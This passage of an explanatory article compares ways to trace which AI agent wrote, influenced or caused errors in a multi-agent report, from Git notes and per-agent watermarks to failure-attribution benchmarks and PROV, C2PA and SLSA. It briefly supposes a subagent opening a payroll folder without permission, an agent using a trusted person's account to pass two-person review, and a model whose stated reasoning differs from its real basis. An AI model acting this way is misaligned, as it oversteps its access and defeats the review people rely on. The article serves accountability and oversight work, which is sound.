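The specification uses the letter N for the line both before and after the move. A programmer who took that literally would search Sunday's record for line 14. In this example, line 14 happens to fall in the same range as the correct line, but in a file with many short ranges the search could easily return the wrong agent.

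The lookup finds the last change to a line, which may not be the one the investigator needs. If Ana had also replaced "rose" with "increased" in the revenue sentence, blame would return her Monday commit, and the investigator would have to go back one more version to find who wrote the number.

Agent Trace has no dedicated fields for much of what Ana's company wants to know, including who is responsible. Even a `human` contributor has no name. A company could put one in the free-form `metadata` field, but other companies' tools would not look for it there. Subagents have no names either, so if the research and drafting subagents both run model-7, only their conversation links distinguish them. The research subagent may not appear at all, because it changed no files and Agent Trace counts only file changes as contributions.

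The specification requires very little. The contributor and the commit hash are both optional, and the minimal example omits the hash, although the second step of the lookup fails without it. The specification has no signature field, so proving that a session happened as described would require separately signed records. Cursor leaves storage to implementers and hopes that open-source projects will work out how to handle rebases and merges.

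### How Git AI keeps the record attached

Rebases are a serious problem for any record that identifies a commit by its hash. A *rebase* replays existing commits on top of a newer version of the project, and each replayed commit gets a new hash. A *squash* combines several commits into one, which also gets a new hash. A record filed under an old hash then points to a commit that is no longer in the project's history. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, avoids part of the problem by giving each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase.

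Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, is meant to solve this problem for Git itself. In its April 2026 assessment of Agent Trace, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) listed Git AI as an implementation and noted early support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode. However, Git AI's notes use their own layout, so a tool built to read the record shown above could not read them directly.

Git AI uses *hooks*, small commands that a coding agent runs automatically before and after each edit. According to Git AI's version 1.0 announcement, the hook before an edit takes a snapshot of the files and marks everything changed since the previous snapshot as a person's work. The hook after the edit takes another snapshot and marks the new changes as the agent's. When someone commits, the software turns the snapshots into a list of line ranges for each session and stores it in a *Git note*. A note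 belongs to a commit but is stored outside it, so adding one doesn't change the commit's hash, and the hash chain that protects the commit doesn't protect the note.

After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines against the attributions from the old branch and writes new notes. It tries to match lines even if someone adjusted them while resolving a conflict. For a squash, it merges the attributions from all the original commits. The documentation lists known gaps, including `git mv`, which renames files, and `filter-branch`, which rewrites a project's history in bulk.

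Each session's entry in the note includes the agent, the model, a link to the transcript and a human author. Agent Trace has no field for the human author, but this field would contain Ana's name even for a draft she had never read. Git AI has since added a setting for machines where the person coding is not the one named in Git's settings.

Git AI's *Changelog* describes several failures in tracking attribution. Squash merges and pull requests from copied projects sometimes lost their attributions or assigned them to the wrong party. Some teams lost attributions when their systems were under heavy load. In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared server. The developers report fixes for all of these problems, and they now run random sequences of rebases and squashes as an automatic test.

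Another fault listed in the changelog is more serious for measuring AI's share of a project. Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the name or format of an editing tool, and Git AI silently stopped tracking those edits until its developers noticed. Under the version 1.0 design, a change that no agent reports looks like a person's work, so missed edits make AI's share look smaller than it is. Text pasted from a chatbot's website has the same effect, because it triggers no hook.

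Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* presents the software's reliance on agents' reports as a strength, because it never guesses whether text looks machine-written. This is a fair point, since such guesses can be wrong, but the record is only as complete as the agents' reports.

In 2026, Git AI began linking each line to the exact tool call that produced it, and subagents' transcripts to the session that started them. This was the most useful change for work by several agents. An investigator at Ana's company could trace the revenue line to the drafting subagent's edit, and from there to the transcript of the research subagent that supplied the number. With Agent Trace alone, they could trace the line only to the drafting session.

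In September 2026 Git AI's founders joined the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack, they will build tools that show companies what they get for their spending on agents. Git AI's website now describes the project as part of OpenAI. This puts OpenAI in charge of a tool that also measures Codex's competitors Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Since the notes can stay in each user's own repository, a customer who doubts the line counts can at least check them. But accountability requires more accuracy than measuring the return on spending. A finance director comparing the cost of two agents can tolerate a few per cent of misattributed lines, while someone investigating a wrong number may need to know who wrote one of those lines.

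### Recovering the agents from the finished text

Somebody will copy three paragraphs of Ana's report out of Git and into an email to the bank, without any note of who wrote them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which agent wrote each passage from the text alone. The method, called *implicit execution tracing*, is a form of watermarking that uses a separate secret key for each agent.

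A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Implicit execution tracing changes the scores slightly just before the pick:

1. From the agent's key and the text just before, the software derives a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
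2. It adds a small pattern of increases and decreases to the scores in that order. The pattern also depends on the key.
3. It undoes the shuffle and picks a token as usual.

The agent picks slightly more of the tokens its key favours than chance would predict. Because the shuffle changes with the context, the agent does not overuse a few words that a reader would notice.

An auditor who has a registry of all the keys can check for this. For the token at position *j* and each agent *a*, the auditor's software repeats the shuffle and looks up the value *x*ⱼ(*a*) that the agent's pattern would have given to that token. It then averages these values over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

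*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊w₋₁(*a*)) / *w*

The average should be close to zero with the wrong agent's key and slightly positive with the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right key gives an average of 0.3 per token and individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1. A single token then provides almost no evidence. If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the average over 64 tokens falls to 1/8, or 0.125, so an average of 0.3 is 2.4 standard deviations above zero.

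To find the boundaries, the software tracks how far the leading agent's average is ahead of the runner-up's. A handover disturbs that lead, so the software keeps a running total of the lead's deviations from its mean to find where the disturbance is greatest. If the total passes a threshold, the software puts a boundary there. It then assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

Nian and colleagues tested this on 484 tasks with teams of four, five and six agents, all running the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents worked in a chain, a tree or a star around one central agent. The table gives the range of results over all nine combinations of team size and layout. The right-hand column shows how closely the recovered pattern of handovers matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

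| Method | Tokens given to the right agent | Match with the true handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19–32% | Not measured |
| Comparing the text with a prototype for each agent | 73–77% | 0.78–0.83 |
| Two earlier watermarks, with one key per agent | 74–84% | 0.33–0.62 |
| Implicit execution tracing | 82–87% | 0.91–0.95 |

The language models did little better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents and about 17% with six. The advantage over the earlier watermarks is modest for individual tokens, at 2 to 7 percentage points, and much larger for handovers. The best method still assigns about one token in seven to the wrong agent.

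The signal survived some kinds of editing well. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference, apart from a small drop in two of the six-agent settings. Cutting the text to three-quarters of its length reduced token accuracy by 0.6%, translating it into French and back by 2.4%, and translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%. Replacing a tenth of the segments with text that had no signal reduced it by 5.6%. In the cutting, translation and replacement tests, however, the researchers gave the software the true boundaries, which made the task easier. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

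The watermark did not measurably harm the model's answers on two sets of 100 arithmetic and school mathematics problems. With so few problems, a loss of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

Ana's report would be harder to attribute than the text in these tests. The experiments joined the agents' separate outputs end to end, whereas an orchestrator often rewrites what its subagents return. The signal in the rewritten text would then be the orchestrator's, which is correct for the wording but again leaves out the research subagent's contribution. The method also worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or a few sentences. Accuracy fell with 16 tokens and fell further with 256, where two runs of the same test disagreed widely. If an agent swapped two digits inside another agent's paragraph, the change would be far too short to detect.

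The method also requires every agent's operator to add the signal during generation and give the auditor a key. This might suit several companies that work on one document and don't want to show each other their logs. It cannot identify the author of a text written without the signal.

### How much did each agent matter?

A company that pays for five agents may care more about whether it needs all five than about which agent wrote which sentence. The usual way to find out is to remove an agent, run the system again and compare the results. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of this method in *Agents That Matter*. Two ways of turning the results into a score for each agent are particularly common.

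*Leave-one-out* takes the score of the full team and subtracts the score of the team without the agent. The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, imagines the agents joining one at a time. It takes the amount an agent adds when it joins and averages that over every possible order of joining. In a team *N* of *n* agents, if *v*(*S*) is the score of the smaller team *S*, the Shapley value of agent *i* is

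φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every team *S* that does not include *i*. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

In an invented example, a team consists of a writer and a checker. The writer alone scores 40 out of 100, and the two together score 60. The checker alone scores 0 because it has nothing to check.

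| | Writer | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer joins first | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Checker joins first | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Leave-one-out | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Leave-one-out gives the writer 60 − 0 = 60 points and the checker 60 − 40 = 20. That makes 80, although the team scored only 60. Leave-one-out counts 20 points twice because the two agents earn them only together, and removing either one loses them. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally and always adds up to the team's score, but the equal split is only a convention.

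Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If a team has two identical writers and either could do the whole job, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Lu and colleagues tested teams of agents running GPT-5.4 on four sets of tasks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like world, office work, research questions and programming. The teams had four or five members, and some arrangements added an orchestrator. The researchers calculated the scores from 100 tasks in each set and ran each configuration three times.

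The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because it needs a result for every possible team. Six agents can form 63 non-empty teams, whereas leave-one-out needs only the full team and the six teams missing one agent. In practice, leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens and usually ranked the agents in a similar order. Its average rank correlation with the Shapley value was between 0.66 and 0.82, where 1 would be the same order. Agreement was much worse on the office tasks, at 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the agents in those tasks had the same role, and leave-one-out gave most of the team a score near zero, much as it did with the identical writers.

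Asking a language model what would have happened without a particular agent takes less compute, but it worked badly. On the Minecraft tasks, the model's predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted that the smaller team would succeed when it actually failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. This result is a reason to be cautious about an orchestrator's account of how much each subagent contributed.

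The scores also depend on what "without the agent" means. When the researchers removed the orchestrator, many teams could not function, so it received much of the credit. When they instead replaced each agent's model with a different one, the credit was spread more evenly. Removal shows which roles the system cannot work without, and replacement shows where the choice of model matters. Neither is a good guide to which agent's instructions need rewriting. Using removal scores to choose one agent for better instructions led to a success rate of 44.2%, compared with 48.0% when the choice was based on a leave-one-out test of the new instructions themselves. On the office tasks, removing one well-chosen agent raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%.

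Lu and colleagues studied a medical system in which agents with different roles discuss a case. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on a test of medical ethics. The ranking of agents by their effect on accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by their effect on ethics. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but improved the ethics score the most. Replacing the models behind the Specialist and two other agents together raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and left accuracy unchanged. Agents can therefore be ranked by contribution only after someone has chosen what to measure.

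All of these scores are averages over many tasks, so they describe how a team usually works and can't show what happened in a particular report. They would also be hard to obtain for people, because Ana's company can run its orchestrator 300 times without the drafting subagent but can't repeat the quarter without Ana.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Researchers call the task of explaining one wrong result *failure attribution*. The best-known test for it is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes the test as a set of 184 logs of failed tasks. A program designed the agent teams behind 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Human experts discussed each log until they agreed on which agent was responsible and at which step.

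The step they had to find is the *decisive error step*, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that caused the system to fail. If the research subagent reads the wrong table at step 4, the drafting subagent copies the figure at step 9 and Ben's review agent approves it at step 12, the rule selects only step 4, although the later two also contributed to the failure. This is reasonable for repairing software, where the first fault is usually the one to fix, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a reviewer had been careless.

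Finding the agent is much easier than finding the step. In Nian and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the right agent in 54% of cases when it read the whole log at once, but the right step in only 12.5%. When it went through the log step by step, it found the right step twice as often, but its accuracy on agents dropped to 35%. A long log may have dozens of steps to choose from but only four or five agents.

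The researchers also removed the agents' names from the logs, and accuracy on agents fell to 4% or less. Using names recovered through implicit execution tracing raised it to 21–25%, still less than half the best result with the names intact.

Newer methods have raised the scores. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When for a method that models how an error spreads from one agent to the next. Every method it compared was still markedly less accurate at identifying steps than agents. One variant in the paper, Direct LLM Screening, found the right agent in 53% of the hand-designed system's logs and the right step in 19%.

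These figures may understate how well a careful investigation would do today. The agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama is weak at reading long logs. An exact match is also a strict criterion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, also counts an answer as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That is closer to what an investigator needs, because someone who knows the mistake is around step 9 can read the neighbouring steps.

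A set of 184 logs is small, and the labels depend on experts' judgement after the event. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor from the same year, was built by inserting an error at a known point in successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This gave 12,326 failures with known causes, from 15 agent frameworks. However, the errors are artificial. In real work, two small misunderstandings may be harmless separately and disastrous together, and a test that inserts one error at a time will rarely include such a case.

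*BLADE* (2026) uses Who&When Pro but makes the test stricter by not giving the attribution method the correct answer to the task. Ana's company would have an easier job because it already knows that revenue was 2.4 million, so it could search the logs for the first place where 4.2 appears. Many failures can't be traced this way, such as when a report's figures are all correct but its conclusion is misleading.

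*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether one correct label always exists. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, uses expert labels and allows more than one defensible view of the same failure. If the orchestrator asked a subagent for "the revenue table" and the folder contained two, one expert might blame the vague instruction and another might blame the subagent for not asking which table was meant. A method that confidently blamed either one alone would be wrong about this case.

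### Origin, influence and fault

Suppose the research subagent did read the wrong table, and the drafting subagent copied 4.2 million exactly as received. A line-level record would correctly attribute the revenue line to the drafting subagent, while failure attribution would correctly trace the error to the research subagent, which wrote nothing in the report. If the company removed each agent in turn over a hundred reports, the orchestrator would probably get the highest score, because without it there would be no reports.

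These results measure different things, so they don't conflict, and no formula converts one into another. Origin describes a passage of text and is measured in lines or tokens. Influence describes an agent within a particular team and is measured by whatever score the company chose. Fault describes a step in a single run, and someone has to decide what that step should have produced before calling it a mistake.

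Confusing them can lead to bad decisions. If the research subagent finds the right figures in 98 out of 100 reports, removing it over this one error would make the reports worse. The drafting subagent may have written nine-tenths of the text but had little influence, if the orchestrator could have written it just as well. Ben's review agent wrote nothing and is not at fault under the earliest-error rule, but it approved the wrong figure.

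## How do provenance standards represent agents and the people behind them?

Provenance standards cover what agents read as well as what they wrote, so they can include the research subagent, which an Agent Trace record can leave out. Some can also express that one party worked for another. PROV describes the history of a work as a graph. Content Credentials attach a signed history to the published file, while in-toto and SLSA provide signed statements about steps in software production. These standards were mostly designed for web data, photographs and software releases. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension of PROV, adds the parts specific to AI agents.

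### Entities, activities and agents in PROV

PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file, so Sunday's draft and Monday's report are two entities even if they share a file name. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. The third type, the *agent*, includes Ana and her company as well as her software.

Moreau and Missier put the names of the relations in the past tense because a provenance record describes what happened, as opposed to what may happen later. Five of them matter most here:

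| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another in an activity |

The fourth relation lets PROV credit an entity directly to an agent when the activity that produced it is unknown or unimportant.

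An association can also include a *plan*, an entity that represents the steps an agent meant to follow. The orchestrator's instruction to the research subagent fits this definition fairly well, so a PROV record can distinguish who gave the instructions for a piece of work from who produced it.

### What delegation does and doesn't transfer

When one agent delegates work to another in PROV, the delegating agent "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work", in Moreau and Missier's definition. If the research subagent acts for the orchestrator and the orchestrator acts for Ana, then both the orchestrator and Ana keep some responsibility. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All four are responsible in some way, but PROV doesn't specify how much responsibility each bears.

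That is sensible for a standard meant for any country and any line of business, but it means Ana's company can't identify its responsible person from the delegation chain alone. PROV allows custom roles, so the company could add one called "responsible person" to Ana's link with the publication. However, another company's software would not be able to interpret that role.

The relation is also weaker evidence of permission than its name suggests. Its definition covers authority that an agent assigns to itself and help that an agent gives somebody on its own initiative. A subagent that opened the payroll folder without permission could still appear in a valid record as acting on Ana's behalf. Proof of permission has to come from elsewhere, such as a signed delegation token.

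Even the direction of the relation is easy to get wrong. The first name is the delegate, so `actedOnBehalfOf(research, orchestrator)` means the research subagent worked for the orchestrator. *Eg-37-delegation-direction*, an example by Soiland-Reyes for the PROV working group, includes a diagram of a secretary with access to a manager's email. The standard's names for its terms made the diagram seem to show that the manager was the secretary. A reader who made the same mistake with Ana's report would conclude that she worked for her orchestrator.

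### Tracing the 4.2 million through a graph

Suppose that the research subagent opened a table of sales targets, where the target for the quarter was 4.2 million euros, and never opened the table of actual revenue. In PROV-N, the standard's notation for human readers, a shortened record could look like this:

```
agent(company, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ana, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
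agent(orchestrator, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(research, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(drafting, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

entity(instruction, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
entity(targets, [ex:revenue="4.2"])
entity(figures, [ex:revenue="4.2"])
entity(draft, [ex:revenue="4.2"])
entity(report, [ex:revenue="4.2"])

activity(gather)
activity(write)
activity(publish)

used(gather, targets)
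wasGeneratedBy(figures, gather)
used(write, figures)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, write)
used(publish, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(report, publish)

wasAssociatedWith(gather, research, instruction)
wasAssociatedWith(write, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(publish, ana)
wasAttributedTo(instruction, orchestrator)

actedOnBehalfOf(research, orchestrator, gather)
actedOnBehalfOf(drafting, orchestrator, write)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, ana)
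actedOnBehalfOf(ana, company)
```

To find the source of the wrong figure, an investigator starts at the report and alternates between two moves. The first goes from an entity to the activity that generated it, and the second goes from that activity to the entities it used. In SPARQL, a common query language for graphs, the whole walk is one expression (leaving out the prefixes): `report (wasGeneratedBy/used)* ?source`. It returns four entities, and a look at the associations adds the agents:

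| Entity | Revenue | Activity that generated it | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | 4.2 | publish | Ana |
| draft | 4.2 | write | Drafting subagent |
| figures | 4.2 | gather | Research subagent |
| targets | 4.2 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The number was 4.2 at every step, so nobody swapped any digits. It came from a table of targets. The investigator can then read the instruction to see whether the orchestrator named that table or left the choice to the subagent. The investigator could also trace forward from the table to find any other reports with the same mistake.

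The query was easy because the research subagent opened only one table. If it had opened five, the graph would show that the activity used all five, and the investigator would have to check each of them. PROV has another relation, wasDerivedFrom, for the table that affected the result, but somebody has to know which one that was. Moreau and Missier compare a table that was opened but didn't affect the result to paint that a painter mixes but never puts on the canvas. The graph also can't show the table of actual revenue, because nobody opened it, so the investigator has to know that it exists.

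The graph omits Ben's review for brevity. PROV could represent the review as an activity associated with his review agent, which acted on his behalf. It could equally associate the activity with Ben himself, and the company's software will record it that way if it detects only Ben's account.

Provenance records can conflict, so it matters who wrote each one. PROV lets people group statements into a named *bundle* and attribute the bundle to whoever made them. The orchestrator's bundle might record that the research subagent used the table of actual revenue, while the file server's bundle records that it used the table of targets. An investigator could keep both bundles and would probably trust the file server's. But PROV itself has no signatures, so anybody could write a bundle and attribute it to the file server.

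### Prompts and responses in PROV-AGENT

The graph shows that the research subagent opened the wrong table, but not the prompt it sent to its language model or the response it received. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for both. It comes from researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories where agents are starting to make decisions in long scientific computations.

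| Class in PROV-AGENT | Type in PROV | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The research subagent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of its file-reading tool |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to the language model |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| Prompt | Entity | The text sent to the model |
| ResponseData | Entity | The model's answer |

PROV's own relations connect agents, model invocations and tool runs. A model invocation uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which the record attributes to the agent. The record also links the tool run to the invocations that informed it. Ordinary computing tasks and their data are in the same graph, so a query can trace an agent's decision to the data behind it without switching systems.

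Flowcept, an open-source program, records all this while the agents run. It builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. When an MCP server starts, Flowcept creates an entry for the agent. The programmer puts a one-line marker, called a decorator, above the code of each tool, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. Calls to the language model go through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the model's details. A central service combines these records in one database.

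With this design the agent doesn't write its own history, which is a clear advantage over asking an orchestrator for a summary. The record still depends on the programmer, because a tool without the decorator or a model call outside the wrapper wouldn't be recorded.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. The printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model uses sensor data from each layer to predict the results of several possible settings for the next layers, and another program scores the options. An agent running GPT-4o then picks one, taking its earlier decisions into account. A print can have thousands of layers, so one invented reason at layer 2 could affect every layer above it.

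The researchers showed five queries. They traced a decision back to the original sensor data, listed the scores the agent could choose from, and retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. They also followed a decision's influence on later layers and looked for where bad data had entered and what it had reached. Users can ask these questions in ordinary language through a chat window. At Ana's company, the prompt and response could show whether the model had picked the table of targets from a list or had seen only that one.

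One of the queries treats the model's response as the reasoning behind its decision, but a model's explanation can differ from what determined its answer.

Souza and colleagues rightly call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They give no figures for how completely Flowcept captures events, how much it slows the work down, or how often the chat window answers correctly. The implementation also records only an agent's ID and name. The model allows more detail, such as the version of each tool, but without that information an investigator can't tell whether somebody changed the research subagent between two reports.

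PROV-AGENT represents people in less detail than agents. It connects a person or organisation to a *campaign*, the broadest unit of work in the model, but the paper describes no link from an individual agent to the person it worked for. Because PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a company could add this link with actedOnBehalfOf.

### Content Credentials for the published file

A PROV graph normally stays in a database, so Ana's email to the bank would not include it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, designed Content Credentials to go inside the file. They started with photographs and video but also work for PDFs and common Office formats. The structure described here comes from the version 2.3 specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, although C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version.

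A Content Credential, or *manifest*, consists of statements called *assertions*, a *claim* that lists them with their hashes, and a digital signature on the claim. One assertion has to contain a hash of the file's content, so that nobody can move the manifest to a different file. For the PDF of Ana's report, a simplified manifest with invented values might contain:

```
claim generator: ReportAgent 3.1
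signer: Ana's company
created assertions:
  action: c2pa.created
    digitalSourceType: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  ingredient: figures from the research subagent
    relationship: inputTo
  hash of the PDF's content
gathered assertions:
  "Reviewed by Ben"
signature: (made with the company's key)
```

The manifest marks AI generation in the *action*. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must show whether somebody created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. For a newly generated file, the action is `c2pa.created` and the source type is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, a term from a vocabulary maintained by the press standards body IPTC. Later actions can record edits, and an action can name the software that performed it.

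The mark is accurate only if whoever sets it is honest. In May 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) added an option to its signing tool that labels a file as a new creation. The person running the tool chooses the source type, which can be `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` for AI-generated media or `digitalCapture` for a camera photograph. The signature is valid even if the choice is false.

*Ingredients* are the earlier files used to make a new one. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the software should copy that manifest into the new file, so the history can span several agents and companies. The relationship `inputTo` marks material that a process such as an AI model used as input. When an ingredient has no manifest, C2PA requires the validator (the program that checks the credentials) to report that its provenance is unknown, except when the relationship is `inputTo`. A table of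 sales targets in a shared folder, recorded as `inputTo`, will almost never have a manifest, so Ana's readers would not be told that its provenance is unknown.

The signer holds the signing key and is often the company behind a camera or an editing program. The specification attributes only the *created* assertions to the signer. It puts anything supplied by another part of the workflow, such as information typed in by a person, among the *gathered* assertions. If someone typed "Reviewed by Ben", the company's signature would make any later change to that line detectable, but the company would not be vouching for it.

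Version 1.0 of the C2PA standard itself allowed verifiable credentials, which are signed digital proofs of identity, for the people involved in making the assertions. By August 2024, C2PA's slides listed identity as an extension from a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (C2PA, 2024). Ben could use that extension to sign a statement with his own credential. Otherwise, the signature supports only the company's name.

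Ana can use an *update manifest* on Monday to add to the history without changing the text. It may contain only a few actions, including "published". If she corrects even one digit, she needs a new standard manifest with a new hash.

Software that reads the credentials distinguishes a *valid* manifest, which nobody has altered, from a *trusted* one, whose signer's certificate also traces back to an approved list. Neither label means the content is true, so a report with the wrong revenue could pass every check. C2PA (2025) states that the credentials show only whether the provenance information is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true.

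### What happens when somebody copies the report

Sending the whole PDF to the bank preserves its credentials, but taking a screenshot or re-exporting it with ordinary software can remove them. C2PA recommends backing them up with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content. Either can help software find the lost manifest in a repository. According to the guidance, people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks, and fingerprints match only approximately.

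Provenance is harder to preserve in plain text. Since version 2.3, software can hide a manifest in a text file as invisible Unicode characters. If Ana copies three paragraphs into an email, the hash no longer matches, so the validator must reject the manifest and can at best indicate that the text seems to be part of a larger signed document. The agent watermarks that Nian and colleagues tested survive this kind of cutting much better, though they contain no history.

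Adoption is also at an early stage. C2PA began checking products for conformance in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by mid-May 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a technical study of the specifications, advises against relying on them yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. The copy of an internal quarterly report that goes to the bank is close to a financial disclosure.

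### Signed steps and two trusted persons

A standard for software supply chains requires somebody to check a work before publication, because one malicious change to a popular program can reach millions of computers. PROV and Content Credentials have no such requirement.

The underlying format is in-toto, an open-source framework for *attestations*, which are signed statements that a named party performed or checked a step. An in-toto statement has a *subject*, which identifies a file or commit by its hash, and a *predicate*, which contains whatever the signer wants to state about it. Ana's company could define its own predicate for reviews:

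```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto Statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "quarterly report",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "(hash of the reviewed commit)"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "(the company's review format)",
  "predicate": {
    "account": "Ben",
    "performedBy": "Ben's review agent",
    "comparedWithSourceTable": false
  }
}
```

A signed envelope wraps the statement. The last field is specific to this example. The format lets a company record almost anything but requires none of this information. It can distinguish several agents only if each has its own key or name, rather than all signing as Ben.

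Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) adds rules about the steps a project must carry out. Version 1.2 introduced a *source track* for how people write and approve code. Level 1 requires version control, and Level 2 requires a reliable history with evidence of who made each change. At Level 3, the hosting platform must continuously enforce the project's own rules. At Level 4, two *trusted persons* must agree to every change to a protected branch.

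SLSA's *Source* specification defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Two trusted people have to agree to a change, either the person who uploads it and a separate reviewer, or two reviewers. Their agreement has to cover the final version, so any edits made during the review need review too. If an agent uploads a change under its own name, two people have to review it, but if it uses a trusted person's account, the platform will probably count that person as one of the two.

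SLSA (2025) reported in April that the standard's developers had put off the two-party review rule because they couldn't agree whether to include it.

SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a *trusted robot* from a policy, so that it can, for example, merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a program's dependencies, and bots that move code between projects. A robot qualifies only if no single party can influence its identity or code. Ana's orchestrator might pass that test, since she can't change its code by herself. But she can change what it does by writing a different prompt, and the definition doesn't mention prompts. A company that exempted a general-purpose agent would be following the wording of the rule while losing most of its protection.

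SLSA is less specific about recording contributions. It standardises a summary attestation, in which an authority states that a commit meets a certain level. The detailed evidence behind it, including who took part, has no standard format because hosting platforms differ so much. A reader outside the company might therefore learn that a commit passed, but have no common format for reading who wrote or reviewed it. The specification's list of permitted values for the summary also ends at Level 3, so a platform that followed it strictly could not state that a commit had met the two-person requirement.

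### The standards compared

| | PROV | PROV-AGENT | Content Credentials | in-toto and SLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The history of any entity | Agents' tool runs, model calls and data | How a file came about and changed | Steps in producing software, and the rules they met |
| Can it name a responsible person? | It can name people, but not how much responsibility each has | Yes, for a whole campaign | The signer is usually an organisation, and an extension adds people | Yes, in a custom predicate; SLSA requires two humans at Level 4 |
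| Can it distinguish several agents? | Yes | Yes, by ID and name | Yes, through actions and ingredients | Yes, if they have separate names or keys |
| Is the record signed? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it survive copying? | Only if somebody sends it along | Only if somebody sends it along | Yes for the whole file, usually not for a screenshot or an excerpt | An identical copy still matches the hash, but the attestation is a separate file |
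| Does it survive editing? | Yes, if somebody records the new version | Yes, if the edit goes through a tracked tool | Yes, in software that supports it | No, each new version needs a new attestation |

### A combination for Ana's report

Three of these formats together would cover most of Ana's case. A PROV graph with PROV-AGENT's classes would let an investigator trace the wrong figure to the table of targets, and then to the prompt. An in-toto attestation with the graph's hash as its subject could supply the signature that PROV lacks, and a second attestation could cover the review. A Content Credential on the published PDF would show readers outside the company that AI generated the text and that the company signed it. The credential could refer to the internal graph without exposing it, and C2PA also has a way to redact assertions from earlier manifests.

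An investigator can connect the graph, the attestations and the credential only if someone makes sure the research subagent has the same identifier in each. For an ordinary internal report, combining all three is probably more work than it is worth. A PROV graph would have been enough to find the 4.2 million, as long as the file server and the software that runs the agents wrote it and the agents couldn't edit it.

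Even when used together, the standards leave several gaps. PROV can show that Ana and her company share responsibility, but not how they divide it. An attestation can include a statement that Ana authorised the research subagent to open a folder, but the statement doesn't prove she had the authority to do so.

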